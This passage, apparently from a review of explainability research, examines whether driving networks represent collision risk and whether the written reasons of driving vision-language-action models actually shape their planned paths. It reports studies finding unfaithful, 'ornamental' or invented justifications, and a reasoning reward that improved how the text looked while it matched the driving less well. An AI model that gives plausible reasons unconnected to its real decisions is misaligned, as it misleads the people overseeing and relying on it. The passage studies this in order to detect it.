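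For the networks that had learned to drive by copying or by reinforcement, the researchers also checked which vehicles the activity carried most information about. With more training data, distant vehicles became less prominent, but vehicles that were approaching, and so hazards, remained prominent along with vehicles that were moving away and merely close. In episodes that ended in a collision, the signal for vehicles near the car became strong mainly in the last second, too late to avoid them. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles, the networks drove off the road more often, although driving should have become easier. Other cars were evidently affecting the networks in ways that had nothing to do with avoiding a crash.

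Jeon and colleagues then tested whether the networks use these internal numbers. They altered the numbers for one vehicle, usually to put its predicted position in the car's path and otherwise to correct a wrong prediction. A second probe, on a later layer, read the car's own plan. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for the network that copied people, 37 of 58 for the one that learned by reinforcement and 40 of 64 for the third. This comes close to testing whether a predicted collision makes a car hold back, and it seems that it often does. But the researchers measured the plan the probe read, not the path the car drove. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also warn that a direction found by a probe may happen to steer the output even if the network doesn't normally use the quantity it represents, which would make that quantity look like a cause.

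In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that receives images from one front camera, the car's recent motion and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that represents the planner's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. The features fell into groups for left turns, right turns, slow straight driving and fast straight driving. The researchers could recover the instruction from these groups alone with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The planner receives the instruction as an input, which makes this accuracy less impressive.

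Features that respond to the scene are more informative. The researchers edited the camera images to turn a green light red or to add a stop sign or a pedestrian, and noted which features changed. In one scene, the red light changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. They then turned up the responsive features one at a time without editing the images. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The correlation between a feature's response to the edit and its effect on braking was 0.172, so the response accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the effect. A feature's response to a pedestrian is therefore weak evidence of whether that feature makes the car brake. All the tests used recorded scenes, in which the planner's choices can't affect what happens next.

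Gagvani and colleagues cite similar work on robot arms in which single features did steer the arm's movements. For driving, *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) reports that learned correlations with no clear causal basis often affect the predictions of end-to-end networks, and calls understanding these networks' concepts a largely open problem. There is fair evidence that some driving networks register where other vehicles are heading, and some evidence that this influences their plans. But neither Jeon's team nor Gagvani's ran the swaps that would distinguish a response to a hazard from a response to a vehicle that is merely close, so describing such a network as responding to "risk of collision" is still a guess.

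### Concepts with no ready word

A network may also use a quantity that people have no word for. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from it that appear to go beyond existing chess knowledge. They showed four top grandmasters positions that exemplify each concept, and all four got better at solving such positions.

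Four players are a small sample, but the result suggests that people can learn a concept from examples before anyone has named it. It also provides a practical measure of success, since someone who has grasped the concept should find better moves. But it can't show that the grandmasters learned the same concept that AlphaZero uses. They could have found the right moves in another way, just as the Pong networks relied on the paddle to locate the ball. It also doesn't show that the concept caused AlphaZero's move in a particular game, which would require intervening on the program.

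### When the words don't quite fit

Suppose the swaps show that the numbers in the driving network mean "within 30 metres". The explanation "I did not change lanes because of a risk of collision" would then mislead a passenger. She would expect the car to wait for a van 40 metres back and closing at 12 metres per second, but it would pull out. She would also be wrong about a slow van close behind, which poses little risk but would still make the car wait. "I did not change lanes because a vehicle was less than 30 metres behind" is barely longer and would give her the right expectation in both cases.

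Many quantities won't have such a neat description. If the numbers behave like "hazard" in 90 swaps out of 100, the right wording depends on the other ten. If the failures are scattered, we can reasonably say that the network predicts collisions and sometimes makes mistakes. Geiger and colleagues allow for such mistakes, since a simple account that is slightly wrong may predict new cases better than a complicated one that fits every known case. But if all ten failures involve motorcycles, "collision" is too broad, and an honest explanation would include the fact that the system doesn't reliably predict collisions with motorcycles.

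When no phrase accurately describes an internal quantity, the explanation can show examples instead, as the chess study did. A developer could see a dozen scenes in which the quantity was high and a dozen similar ones in which it was low. A passenger in traffic can't use such examples and may have to accept a less complete explanation, such as "A van was approaching, but I can't tell whether that is why I stayed." Omitting the second half would be dishonest, even though the first half is true, because anyone who asks why and hears about a van will assume that the van was the reason.

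Developers can also change the network to fit the words. Delfosse and colleagues did this when they removed the opponent from the Pong player's inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a more general method, which trains a network until interchange interventions on it give the results that a chosen account predicts. A car company could use this method to train its planner to contain a quantity that behaves like "hazard". The company would then need to test the planner on swaps it hadn't used in training, including swaps involving slow vans nearby and fast vans further back.

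## How systems learn to produce reasons in words

Developers build most systems that give reasons in words by collecting examples of people giving reasons and training a network to write similar ones. This avoids the slow work of finding the right phrase for a network's internal quantities. The sentences are fluent and usually fit the situation, but the network learns what a person would say about an action, which may have nothing to do with what caused the system to take it.

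### Reasons for a frog's moves

Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) took this approach openly in *Rationalization*. They worked with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They called their method "AI rationalization" and defined it as explaining an agent's behaviour as if a human had performed it. The explanation did not have to reflect how the agent decided. They argued that people often can't observe the reasons for their own behaviour either, and make up plausible ones when pressed, yet listeners still learn something from these explanations.

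Twelve people played the game while thinking aloud, which produced 225 pairs of moves and reasons. The researchers used these pairs to write a grammar, a set of rules that generates a suitable sentence for any move, and used the grammar to produce training examples. They trained a network of a type common in machine translation to take the board before the move, the move and the board afterwards, and produce a sentence. On new moves, the sentence matched the correct rule 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map. Always using the most common rule was right at most 20 per cent of the time.

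This accuracy measures agreement with what a person would say. The network received no information about how the agent had chosen its move, so it would write the same reason if an agent moving at random made the same move on the same board.

The researchers also showed 53 people three robots that behaved identically. One gave the network's reasons, one announced its moves and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave reasons received the most first-place rankings for satisfaction, and one participant felt able to understand its thinking.

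In a follow-up paper, *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected over 2,000 spoken reasons from 60 players and trained two versions of the network directly on them. They now called the sentences "rationales", partly because "rationalization" can suggest making excuses. One version received only the 7 × 7 squares around the frog, which is about as much as an agent needs to play well, and the other received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first produced the rationale that there were cars to the left and in front, and the second produced the rationale that a more central position would leave more time to react.

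In a comparison with 65 participants, 48 had more confidence in the agent when it gave the whole-board reasons, and 15 preferred the other kind. People also preferred the whole-board reasons as explanations of mistakes and surprising moves. If the agent sees only the squares around it, these reasons can cite things that could not have influenced it, which may be why people prefer them.

In an earlier test, 128 people rated how well each reason helped them understand "why the agent behaved as it did". They rated the network's reasons well above randomly chosen ones. But human players had made the moves they watched, so the test did not involve any decisions by an AI agent.

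### Driving instructors watching a video

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried to tie verbal explanations more closely to the system. They asked people who knew American traffic rules to watch 6,984 dashcam videos, 77 hours in all, as if they were driving instructors. For each action, the annotators described what the driver was doing and, in a separate box, explained why.

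One network, the controller, learned to copy the drivers' acceleration and steering from the videos. It divided each image into 240 regions and gave each a weight, so that heavily weighted regions had more influence on its output. A second network learned to write the annotators' descriptions and reasons. It always received the controller's chosen acceleration and change of course, but the researchers varied how it looked at the images:

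- With *strong alignment*, it used the controller's own weights.
- With *weak alignment*, it had its own weights, and training penalised it for departing from the controller's.
- With no alignment, it could look anywhere. Kim and colleagues called these explanations rationalisations and the aligned ones "introspective".

In one clip, the controller attended to the car in front. The aligned networks wrote that this car was moving slowly, while the unaligned network missed it and wrote that the car was turning right.

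Three judges then rated explanations for 250 clips. A majority accepted 66.0 per cent of the explanations with weak alignment, 64.0 per cent of those with none (the rationalisations) and 62.4 per cent of those with strong alignment. The gap between weak alignment and none is five clips, which could easily be chance. The ratings also measure only plausibility. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong alignment did worst because it makes explanations follow the controller more closely, and the controller also attends to places where, for example, a stop sign might have been.

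An aligned explanation may not be faithful either, because it relies on attention maps, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some regions these maps weight heavily may have no effect on the controller's behaviour. They also point out that the reasons used for training are post hoc rationalisations, because observers, not the drivers, wrote them.

Much of a reason can come from the action alone. To check how consistent annotators were, Kim and colleagues took 165 clips in which two annotators had described the action in identical words, and measured how far the wording of their reasons overlapped. The score was 201. When they replaced one of the reasons with one from a different video of the same action, the score was still 137. Randomly chosen reasons scored 28 in a larger set of clips. If a car stops, "because the light is red" is a good guess even without looking at the road. A network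 trained on such examples can do fairly well by learning which reasons usually go with which actions.

### Explaining one model with another

In both projects, one model explains another. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) opposes this practice for decisions such as bail and parole. Rudin mainly discusses simple models that reproduce a complicated model's outputs, but the argument also applies to networks that write reasons.

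Rudin argues that a second model used to explain the original must be wrong in some cases. If it always matched the original, people could use it instead. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in a tenth of cases, and users can't tell which.

The more serious objection is that the second model can match the outputs but give the wrong reasons. Suppose a system predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so a simple model that used race might reproduce the predictions fairly well. Anyone who relied on that model for an explanation would wrongly conclude that the system predicts someone's arrest because they are black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use. Rudin would call such second models "summaries of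 predictions" and would replace the original with a model that people can read. Three rules about age and past crimes predicted arrests as accurately as COMPAS.

Several philosophers reply that science also explains things with models that are strictly false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, argues that a simple explanatory model can be an *idealisation* of the original, a deliberate distortion that helps people understand it. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that scientists have never required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. A Cardiff University article, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), proposes a practical test, that leaving out a detail is harmless unless the omission misleads someone about what to do to get a different result. For example,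 the ideal gas law ignores the attraction between molecules but still explains how most gases behave. It goes wrong only when the attraction matters, such as when it implies that cooling a gas would have prevented an explosion when it would not.

This answers Rudin's first argument well and fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees, but it doesn't answer Rudin's second argument. An explanation that cites race instead of criminal history gives the wrong cause and would lead a defendant's lawyer to pursue the wrong issue, so it also fails the gas-law test. Similarly, "I stayed because of a van" may be a good explanation even though it leaves out nearly everything about the planner. But if the car stayed because of its exit, the sentence is false, and simplification doesn't excuse the error.

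Rudin's remedy is also harder to apply to driving, because a car has to interpret camera images, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought large gains there. Many developers have instead trained the network that drives the car to write the reasons too.

### How Alpamayo-R1 learns its reasons

NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* is a prominent example. Its training data include 700,000 short video segments with a "chain of causation", a sentence or two linking a driving decision to its causes. The label is produced as follows:

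1. **Choose a moment.** It usually falls half a second before the recorded car starts to brake, steer or otherwise change what it is doing.
2. **List possible causes.** These must be visible in the two seconds before that moment.
3. **Identify the decision.** The labeller watches the next six seconds and picks the first decision the driver made, from a fixed list.
4. **Write the reason.** It may cite only causes from the first list, along with the route or traffic rules where they apply.

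People are meant to check or write about a tenth of the labels. The language model GPT-5 generates the rest from the video, the car's path and its movements. NVIDIA introduced the two-second limit because earlier data sets often explained decisions by events that happened later. Labellers must also prefer immediate causes, so if a car stops in a queue, they cite the stopped car ahead rather than the red light beyond it. When NVIDIA used GPT-5 to check whether the stated causes explained the decisions, these labels scored 133 per cent higher than free-form ones. GPT-5's verdicts matched people's 92 per cent of the time.

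Labellers explain what the recorded driver did, but nobody asked the driver for the reason. Suppose a driver stays behind a slow lorry while a van passes. NVIDIA has a category for this, preparation for a lane change, but the labeller has to infer that the driver wanted to overtake. In an eight-second clip, a driver waiting for the van to pass may look exactly like one waiting for an exit. Unless the labeller knows the route, they will probably cite the van as the reason.

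The human labellers can see a view from above with surrounding vehicles marked, but in the main experiments the model received images from only two forward-facing cameras. A label could therefore correctly cite a van approaching from behind that doesn't appear in the model's images. A model trained on many such labels might learn to mention vans in situations where one is usually present. The whole-board Frogger network had the same fault.

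When Alpamayo-R1 drives, it takes in the images and the car's recent motion, writes its reason and then plans a path. Each output can depend on everything before it, so the probability of a particular reason and path in a given scene is

P(reason, path | scene) = P(reason | scene) × P(path | scene, reason).

A smaller network plans the path. It starts from random numbers and refines them over several steps into accelerations and curves for about the next six seconds. At each step it can use the text and what the main network extracted from the images. The formula allows the path to depend on the reason but doesn't require it. If the planner ignored the text, P(path | scene, reason) would equal P(path | scene), and the formula would still hold.

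### What the rewards encourage

After training the model on the labels, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning with three rewards. For *reasoning*, another AI model compares the text with the reference label and scores it from 0 to 5. For *consistency*, a set of rules gives 1 if the action described in the text matches the path and 0 if it doesn't. The third reward covers the path itself, which should be smooth, avoid collisions and stay close to what the recorded driver did. The table shows the results of adding these rewards one at a time. Path error is the average distance from the recorded path, and a close encounter is a near miss or worse with another road user.

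| Training | Path error | Reasoning score | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + consistency reward | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded the model only for its reasoning, its reasons resembled the labels much more closely but matched the car's own path less often. Anyone who read only the text would have thought the model had become better at explaining itself. The consistency reward corrected the mismatch and also made the path more accurate.

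Consistency is a weak requirement, however. A model that writes "keeping lane because a van is approaching" earns the full consistency reward if the path stays in the lane, even if the exit determined the path. The rules check the part of the sentence before "because". The reasoning reward only compares the part after it with what a labeller wrote about someone else's driving. None of the three rewards depends on whether the stated reason influenced the path.

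NVIDIA also compared Alpamayo-R1 with a version trained on the same clips without any text. In difficult scenes, writing reasons reduced the path error from 0.994 to 0.868 metres. These errors are for the best of six predicted paths, so they aren't comparable with the table. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road 11 per cent of the time with reasons and 17 per cent without. Close encounters fell from 4 to 3 per cent, well within the margin of error.

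These gains are good evidence that training on reasons improves driving, but they don't show that the car acts on the reasons it writes. Learning to write about cones and pedestrians could make the network better at detecting them in images, which could help the path planner even if it didn't use the written reasons. Researchers have since tested whether the car acts on its reasons by altering the text.

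### Labels written by someone who knows the outcome

Labellers who know what the driver did next may find it too easy to explain. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, using 100 scenes in which the driver braked hard, stopped or turned sharply. They gave a large language model 12 images and the car's current motion, and asked it to reason about the scene and choose a manoeuvre. They then repeated this with ten added points showing the path the car later took. The instructions were otherwise identical, and neither version asked the model to justify the path.

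Two people rated all 200 pieces of reasoning without knowing which had been written with the path. They found severe hallucinations, such as an invented object or sign that mattered to the decision, in 50.0 per cent of those written with the path and 29.0 per cent of those written without it. In one case, a model that could see that the car would turn invented a sign requiring the turn. In direct comparisons, the raters preferred the version written without the path 60.5 per cent of the time and the version written with it 24.0 per cent of the time. The rest were ties.

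Since the path was the only difference, it almost certainly caused the increase. A model told that the car turned may supply a reason for the turn even if the images don't contain one. A network trained on such labels learns to cite signs and hazards that aren't there when nothing in the scene explains its planned action. But the scenes were deliberately difficult and there was only one teacher model, so 50 per cent isn't an estimate of how many labels are wrong in ordinary data sets. The path isn't the only source of error, because more than a quarter of the reasoning contained a severe hallucination even without it.

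Alpamayo-R1's labels are partly protected from hindsight, because labellers must find the possible causes in the earlier part of the video. But they choose among these causes after they know the decision. If the list includes both a van and an exit sign, they can still pick whichever makes the better story. Huang and colleagues didn't test this two-stage procedure, which probably reduces invented objects more than wrong choices among real ones.

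Hindsight can also affect the labels in less obvious ways. *WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the procedure to roadworks. Its labelling model gets only past images when it identifies the causes, but it also gets the decision, which it had already chosen with the help of later images. Its input also includes a list of objects marked "on-path" or "peripheral", depending on whether they lie near the path the car later took. A cone that made the driver swerve could be marked "peripheral" because the driver avoided it. The resulting labels reduced the path error by 9 per cent, so labels shaped by hindsight can still improve driving.

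Huang and colleagues propose having the model reason about the scene and state a decision before it sees any paths. It then sees six possible paths and picks the one that best fits its decision. Without extra training, one model picked the real path 56.6 per cent of the time with this method, up from 28.1 per cent when it saw the six paths at the start.

Training the model with a reward for correct picks raised its accuracy to 76.4 per cent. Its reasoning hardly improved, from 0.431 to 0.442 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well it was grounded in the scene. Adding a reward for mentioning the right features of the scene left accuracy about the same, at 77.9 per cent, but raised the reasoning score to 0.658. With a second model, the reward for correct picks alone improved the reasoning score somewhat, from 0.738 to 0.805. A model can therefore learn to make better decisions without learning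 to give much better reasons for them.

### Three relations between text and action

Better labels would make the reasons more sensible, but whether a reason explains a decision depends on how the text and the action are connected when the system runs. The text may come first and influence the action, both may come from shared causes, or the system may fit the text to an action it has already chosen. An engineer could in principle distinguish these by changing the text or the action and leaving the scene alone:

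| Relation | Effect of changing the text | Effect of changing the action |
|---|---|---|
| Text influences action | action changes | none on the text |
| Shared causes | none on the action | none on the text |
| Text fitted to action | none on the action | text changes |

When the text influences the action, it is part of the action's causal basis. If replacing "a van is approaching" with "the left lane is clear" makes the car pull out, the original sentence helped to keep the car in its lane. But that sentence may not describe what led the network to write it. Suppose the network has learned to write about vans whenever it sees an exit sign, because the two often occurred together in training. The exit sign then produces the sentence, the sentence keeps the car in its lane, and the car would stay there even if the road were empty.

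If the text and the action share causes, the text can be faithful even though it has no effect on the action. A speedometer reports a car's speed accurately without making the car move. Similarly, if one internal estimate of the van's closing speed determines both the path and the sentence, the sentence can correctly report why the car stayed. But the sentence can be wrong if the path and the sentence depend on different information. The network might register both the van and the exit, then plan its path from the exit and write its sentence about the van. Supporting such an explanation therefore requires evidence about the internal estimate, such as the swaps that distinguish "hazard" from "within 30 metres".

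An explanation written after the system has acted can still be faithful if the model that writes it also receives a record of how the system decided, such as the planner's scores. The Frogger network received only the board and the move, so it could produce only a justification.

Real systems can combine these relations. Kim's aligned networks used the same view of the road as the controller but also received its chosen action, so they could generate reasons to fit that action. In Alpamayo-R1, the text may influence the path, but both also depend on the camera images.

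## Testing whether a driving model acts on the reasons it states

An engineer can test whether a driving vision-language-action model acts on its written reasons by editing those reasons, keeping the camera images the same and checking whether the planned path changes.

The engineer can also change the scene, for example by erasing the van from the images in the case of the car behind the lorry. The model then writes a new reason and plans a new path. If the model was avoiding the van, the new reason should no longer mention it and the car should pull out. If only the reason changes, either the van had no effect on the path or something else, such as a solid line, was also keeping the car in its lane. If only the path changes, the stated reason is a poor guide to what the model responds to.

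Even if both change, they may simply share a cause, so this test can't replace editing the text.

### The decoupling hypothesis

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) proposed in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that the reasons a driving model writes are largely separate from the path it plans. According to their "Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis", the model learns to plan from shortcuts, such as the car's recent motion, and the written reasons are a by-product.

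Versions of one model were trained on about 50,000 recorded scenes, with different information withheld from each version. The table shows how the versions drove over three seconds in simulation.

| Version | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| All information, writes reasons | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| All information, no reasons | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| No images, no reasons | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasons, but no speed, past positions or route | 79.2 | 6.58% |

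The model drove as well without reasons as with them, but it also drove as well without images. A car that carries on as before will usually be fine for three seconds, so these scores reflect the test as much as the model.

In the first of two more revealing experiments, the team replaced the decision in the model's text with an incompatible one from another scene, and the driving score fell only from 92.4 to 92.2. In the second, they mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement. The planned path then turned the other way, but in every sample they inspected, the text still justified the original direction.

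*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, suggests that a network may learn to ignore its written reason because going straight from images to a path is easier to learn than going through the reason. But Song and colleagues mostly tested models they had trained themselves, so models from other developers might behave differently.

### Editing the reasons of four models

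Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four published models without retraining them: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. All four write their text before they plan a path, but they connect the text to the path differently. AutoVLA produces the text and the path as one sequence. ORION's planner receives an internal summary instead of the words. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) describe Alpamayo-1.5 in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* as having a separate path generator, like Alpamayo-R1's, that can use both the text and the images.

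The team edited each model's own text in five ways. For the car behind the lorry, the edits might look like this:

| Edit | What replaces "Keep lane because a van is approaching on the left" |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Meaningless punctuation of the same length |
| Mistake | "Change lanes because the left lane is clear", written by a language model |
| Negate | A fixed template stating that there is no need to keep the lane |
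| Swap | "Stop for the pedestrian at the crossing", taken from another scene |

Any change of wording can disturb a network a little, even if the meaning stays the same. The team therefore also had a language model paraphrase each reason, and measured the effect of an edit T as

effect of T = d(T) − d(paraphrase),

where d is the average distance between the new path and the path from the unedited text. If the "mistake" edit moves a path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the change of meaning accounts for 0.6.

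The table gives the average effects in metres. The last column shows how far the path moved when the researchers blanked the cameras. They used this shift as a yardstick for each model. They tested ORION on 799 scenes from a data set called DriveLM, the Alpamayo models on 349 driving events recorded by NVIDIA, and AutoVLA on both.

| Model and data | Delete | Filler | Mistake | Negate | Swap | Cameras blanked |
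|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 3.28 |

The three edits that changed the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's written reason moved its path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking its cameras did. Deleting the reason moved the path hardly more than paraphrasing it did. The model evidently doesn't need its written reason to plan its usual path, but a false reason can still change that path.

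AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to changed meaning. Averaged over both models, deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path by 15.7 per cent of the camera effect, while changing its meaning moved the path by 3.3 per cent. The models seem to depend on having some ordinary text in the usual place, but not much on what it says. ORION's result is less clear because the researchers edited the justification that follows its recommended action. The planner could have acted on the recommendation if it was still there.

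Alpamayo-R1 responded to the "mistake" edit but little to the other two changes of meaning. Manalu and colleagues say the version they tested had only supervised training, without the reinforcement learning reported in NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 paper. Alpamayo-1.5 did have reinforcement learning, which may be why its path depends more consistently on the meaning of the text. This explanation is tentative because the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

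It is hard to know whether 19 per cent is a lot, because blanking the cameras is a drastic change and may produce a path far from anything a car would normally do. A fifth of that could still be a serious change. After the "mistake" edit, the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path moved 2.1 metres further than after a paraphrase, more than half the width of a typical lane. But that distance could come from braking as well as steering, and the average could reflect a small shift in every scene or a complete change of plan in a few. Comparing the shift with how far the path must move to carry out the new instruction would be more informative.

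The edited text is also an unnatural input, because the reasons in training mostly agreed with the images. If the text is changed to "the left lane is clear" while the cameras show a van there, the two inputs conflict, and relying on the cameras may be safer. A weak response to false text therefore doesn't prove that the true text had no influence. If the response is strong, the text can affect how the car drives, but, as with swaps inside a network, the effect may come through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

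### Removing the object that the reason mentions

Manalu and colleagues then changed the scene for three of the models, leaving out ORION. They took the object cited in a model's stated reason, marked it in every camera image and erased it with an image-editing program that also removes shadows and reflections. They did this for 157 objects from Alpamayo-1.5's reasons, 164 from Alpamayo-R1's and 104 from AutoVLA's. Five people rated samples of the edited images at 4.6 out of 5 on average.

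When the models ran again, none of the new reasons referred to the erased object as present or relevant. This is good evidence that the objects in the text come from the images and not just from habits of phrasing. However, the path did not always follow the new reason. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it was moving slightly right because of a stopped truck on the left. Without the truck, it wrote that it was moving left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

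That new reason was wrong about the path, whatever the path depended on. The truck may still have played a part in the original decision, because the vehicle on the right, or a bend in the road, may have been enough to produce the same path without it. Erasing one object at a time can't reveal such a backup cause, as in the case of the van and the solid line.

### Stated direction and actual direction

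Manalu and colleagues also compared unedited reasons with unedited paths. In scenes where a model wrote that it would go left or right, they checked which side its path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 cases on DriveLM. Alpamayo-1.5's matched in 71 of 155 and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both no better than chance.

Bends in the road could produce this result even if the model's stated reasons were accurate. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes a case in which Alpamayo-1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. Its path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading. But the lane curved right, and relative to the lane the car had moved left as stated, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. If a model mostly writes about small nudges, bends could determine the side on which its path ends,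 and even accurate reasons would then match that side only about half the time. AutoVLA would have an advantage if its "left" and "right" more often meant turns at junctions. The typical endpoints of its left and right paths on DriveLM were 7 metres apart.

Yu, Feng and Elbaum had people judge 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's reasons, using video of the scene. The judges rejected 50, usually because the reason cited something the images didn't support. Only 16 of the 42 reasons for changing lanes were acceptable. Of the 100 acceptable reasons, 26 didn't match the planned path. The scenes and manoeuvres differed from those in the other study, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but a mismatch in about a quarter of cases is still a lot. The mismatches also matter for safety, since 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

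Agreement between the text and the path doesn't show that the text influenced the path. AutoVLA nearly always went in the direction it stated, yet changing the meaning of its text had little effect, probably because the text and the path draw on the same information. *ORION* (2025), which introduced the model of the same name, presents examples in which the path agrees with the text, and it describes the path as following the reasoning. *VLADriveBench* (2026), which combines measures of agreement with edits to the text, reports that ORION's text agrees well with its actions but doesn't cause them. It also reports that Alpamayo-1.5's text influences its actions even though the two agree poorly.

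### Active, dormant and distracting objects

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, approached the problem from the scene. They sorted the objects in recorded street scenes into three kinds:

- An *active* object affects what the car is doing. Removing it throughout the previous 2 seconds would have changed the car's present speed, acceleration or heading.
- A *dormant* object is not active, but could become so within half a second through one realistic movement of its own.
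- A *distractor* is visible but neither active nor dormant.

When a car drives through a junction, the green light is an active factor, a pedestrian about to step off the kerb is a dormant one, and a parked car is a distractor. A reason that cites the parked car cites something that made no difference to the decision, though it may sound observant.

The definition of "active" relies on removing one object at a time. Taken literally, it would exclude both the van and the solid line when either alone is enough to keep the car in its lane. Chembu and colleagues partly allow for this by requiring the answers to some questions to account for all the active causes in the scene.

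A language model proposed the classifications and people checked them, correcting something in 46 per cent of the scenes. The team turned the results into 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red, and put them to ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason-2 scored highest, with 70.6 per cent, while guessing would have scored 45.8 per cent. Four driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5 with 36.9 per cent. Formatting contributed to some of the low scores, because the team counted an answer as wrong if a program couldn't read it.

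These questions are about the recorded car, driven by a person, so the scores measure how well a model understands the road and other drivers, not how faithfully it explains its own decisions.

The team also measured how closely each model's planned paths matched the recorded ones. This had almost no correlation (about −0.1) with the model's score on the questions. UniDrive-VLA planned the most accurate paths but came seventh on the questions. With only 13 models, a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed. Comparing models also can't show whether any one model's text influences its path.

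### Conflicting results for Alpamayo-1.5

Chembu and colleagues tested whether stated reasons influence driving in four models, using one scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. They replaced each model's reason with five others: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate through, turn left and turn right. They also hid the images, the car's recent motion or both.

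None of the five reasons visibly changed Alpamayo-1.5's path, even when both the images and the recent motion were hidden. OpenREAD, another driving model, responded to the reasons only when it couldn't use the images. The paper's appendix concludes that the driving models' reasoning is "ornamental". This contradicts Manalu and colleagues' finding that false reasons changed Alpamayo-1.5's path.

| | Manalu and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues |
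|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349, with three runs of each | 1 |
| Data | NVIDIA's, in the model's usual format | nuScenes, a different collection |
| False reasons | Edits of the model's own sentence | Five prepared reasons |
| Control for wording | Paraphrase | None described |
| Measure | Distance in metres | Comparison of plotted paths |

The number of scenes alone could explain the conflict. An average shift of about half a metre can include many scenes with no shift, and at an open junction with a green light, the images may leave little doubt about what to do. A small shift could also be hard to see on a plot.

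The input may also have affected the result. The benchmark's printed prompts ask Alpamayo-1.5 to write its path as a list of coordinates, but the model normally produces paths with a separate generator. If the experiment used similar prompts, it may have tested a part of the model that doesn't usually produce the path. The text had no effect even when the model had no other information, which is strange. Either the text never influences this model's path, which other experiments contradict, or something in the set-up kept the text from reaching the model.

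The two studies agree about the effect of removing the text. Chembu and colleagues also found that Alpamayo-1.5's path stayed the same without its stated reason, as long as the model had the images and the car's recent motion. The studies disagree only about the effect of false text, where the larger study is more convincing, especially since *VLADriveBench* also found an influence.

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj also disturbed Alpamayo-R1's sensor inputs and found that its path moved 5.3 times as far when its written reason changed as when it didn't. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model acts on its stated reasons, because a larger disturbance could change both the reason and the path without either affecting the other.

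### When the text carries the decision

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves a model's driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decides. They compared 200 outputs from the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. The driving paths often improved even when the stated reasons stayed the same or got worse.

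They also defined exactly what it would mean for the text to *mediate* the action, so that the scene affects the path only by way of the words. Their models write a description of the scene, then a justification, then a decision such as "keep lane". The path must depend on the scene only through this chain. For the last step, the condition is

P(path | do(decision = d), scene) = P(path | decision = d),

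where "do" means that someone has overwritten the decision. If an engineer changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car must turn right, and nothing in the images may pull it back. If she changes an earlier step, the model must write later steps that fit the change, and the path must then depend only on the last of them.

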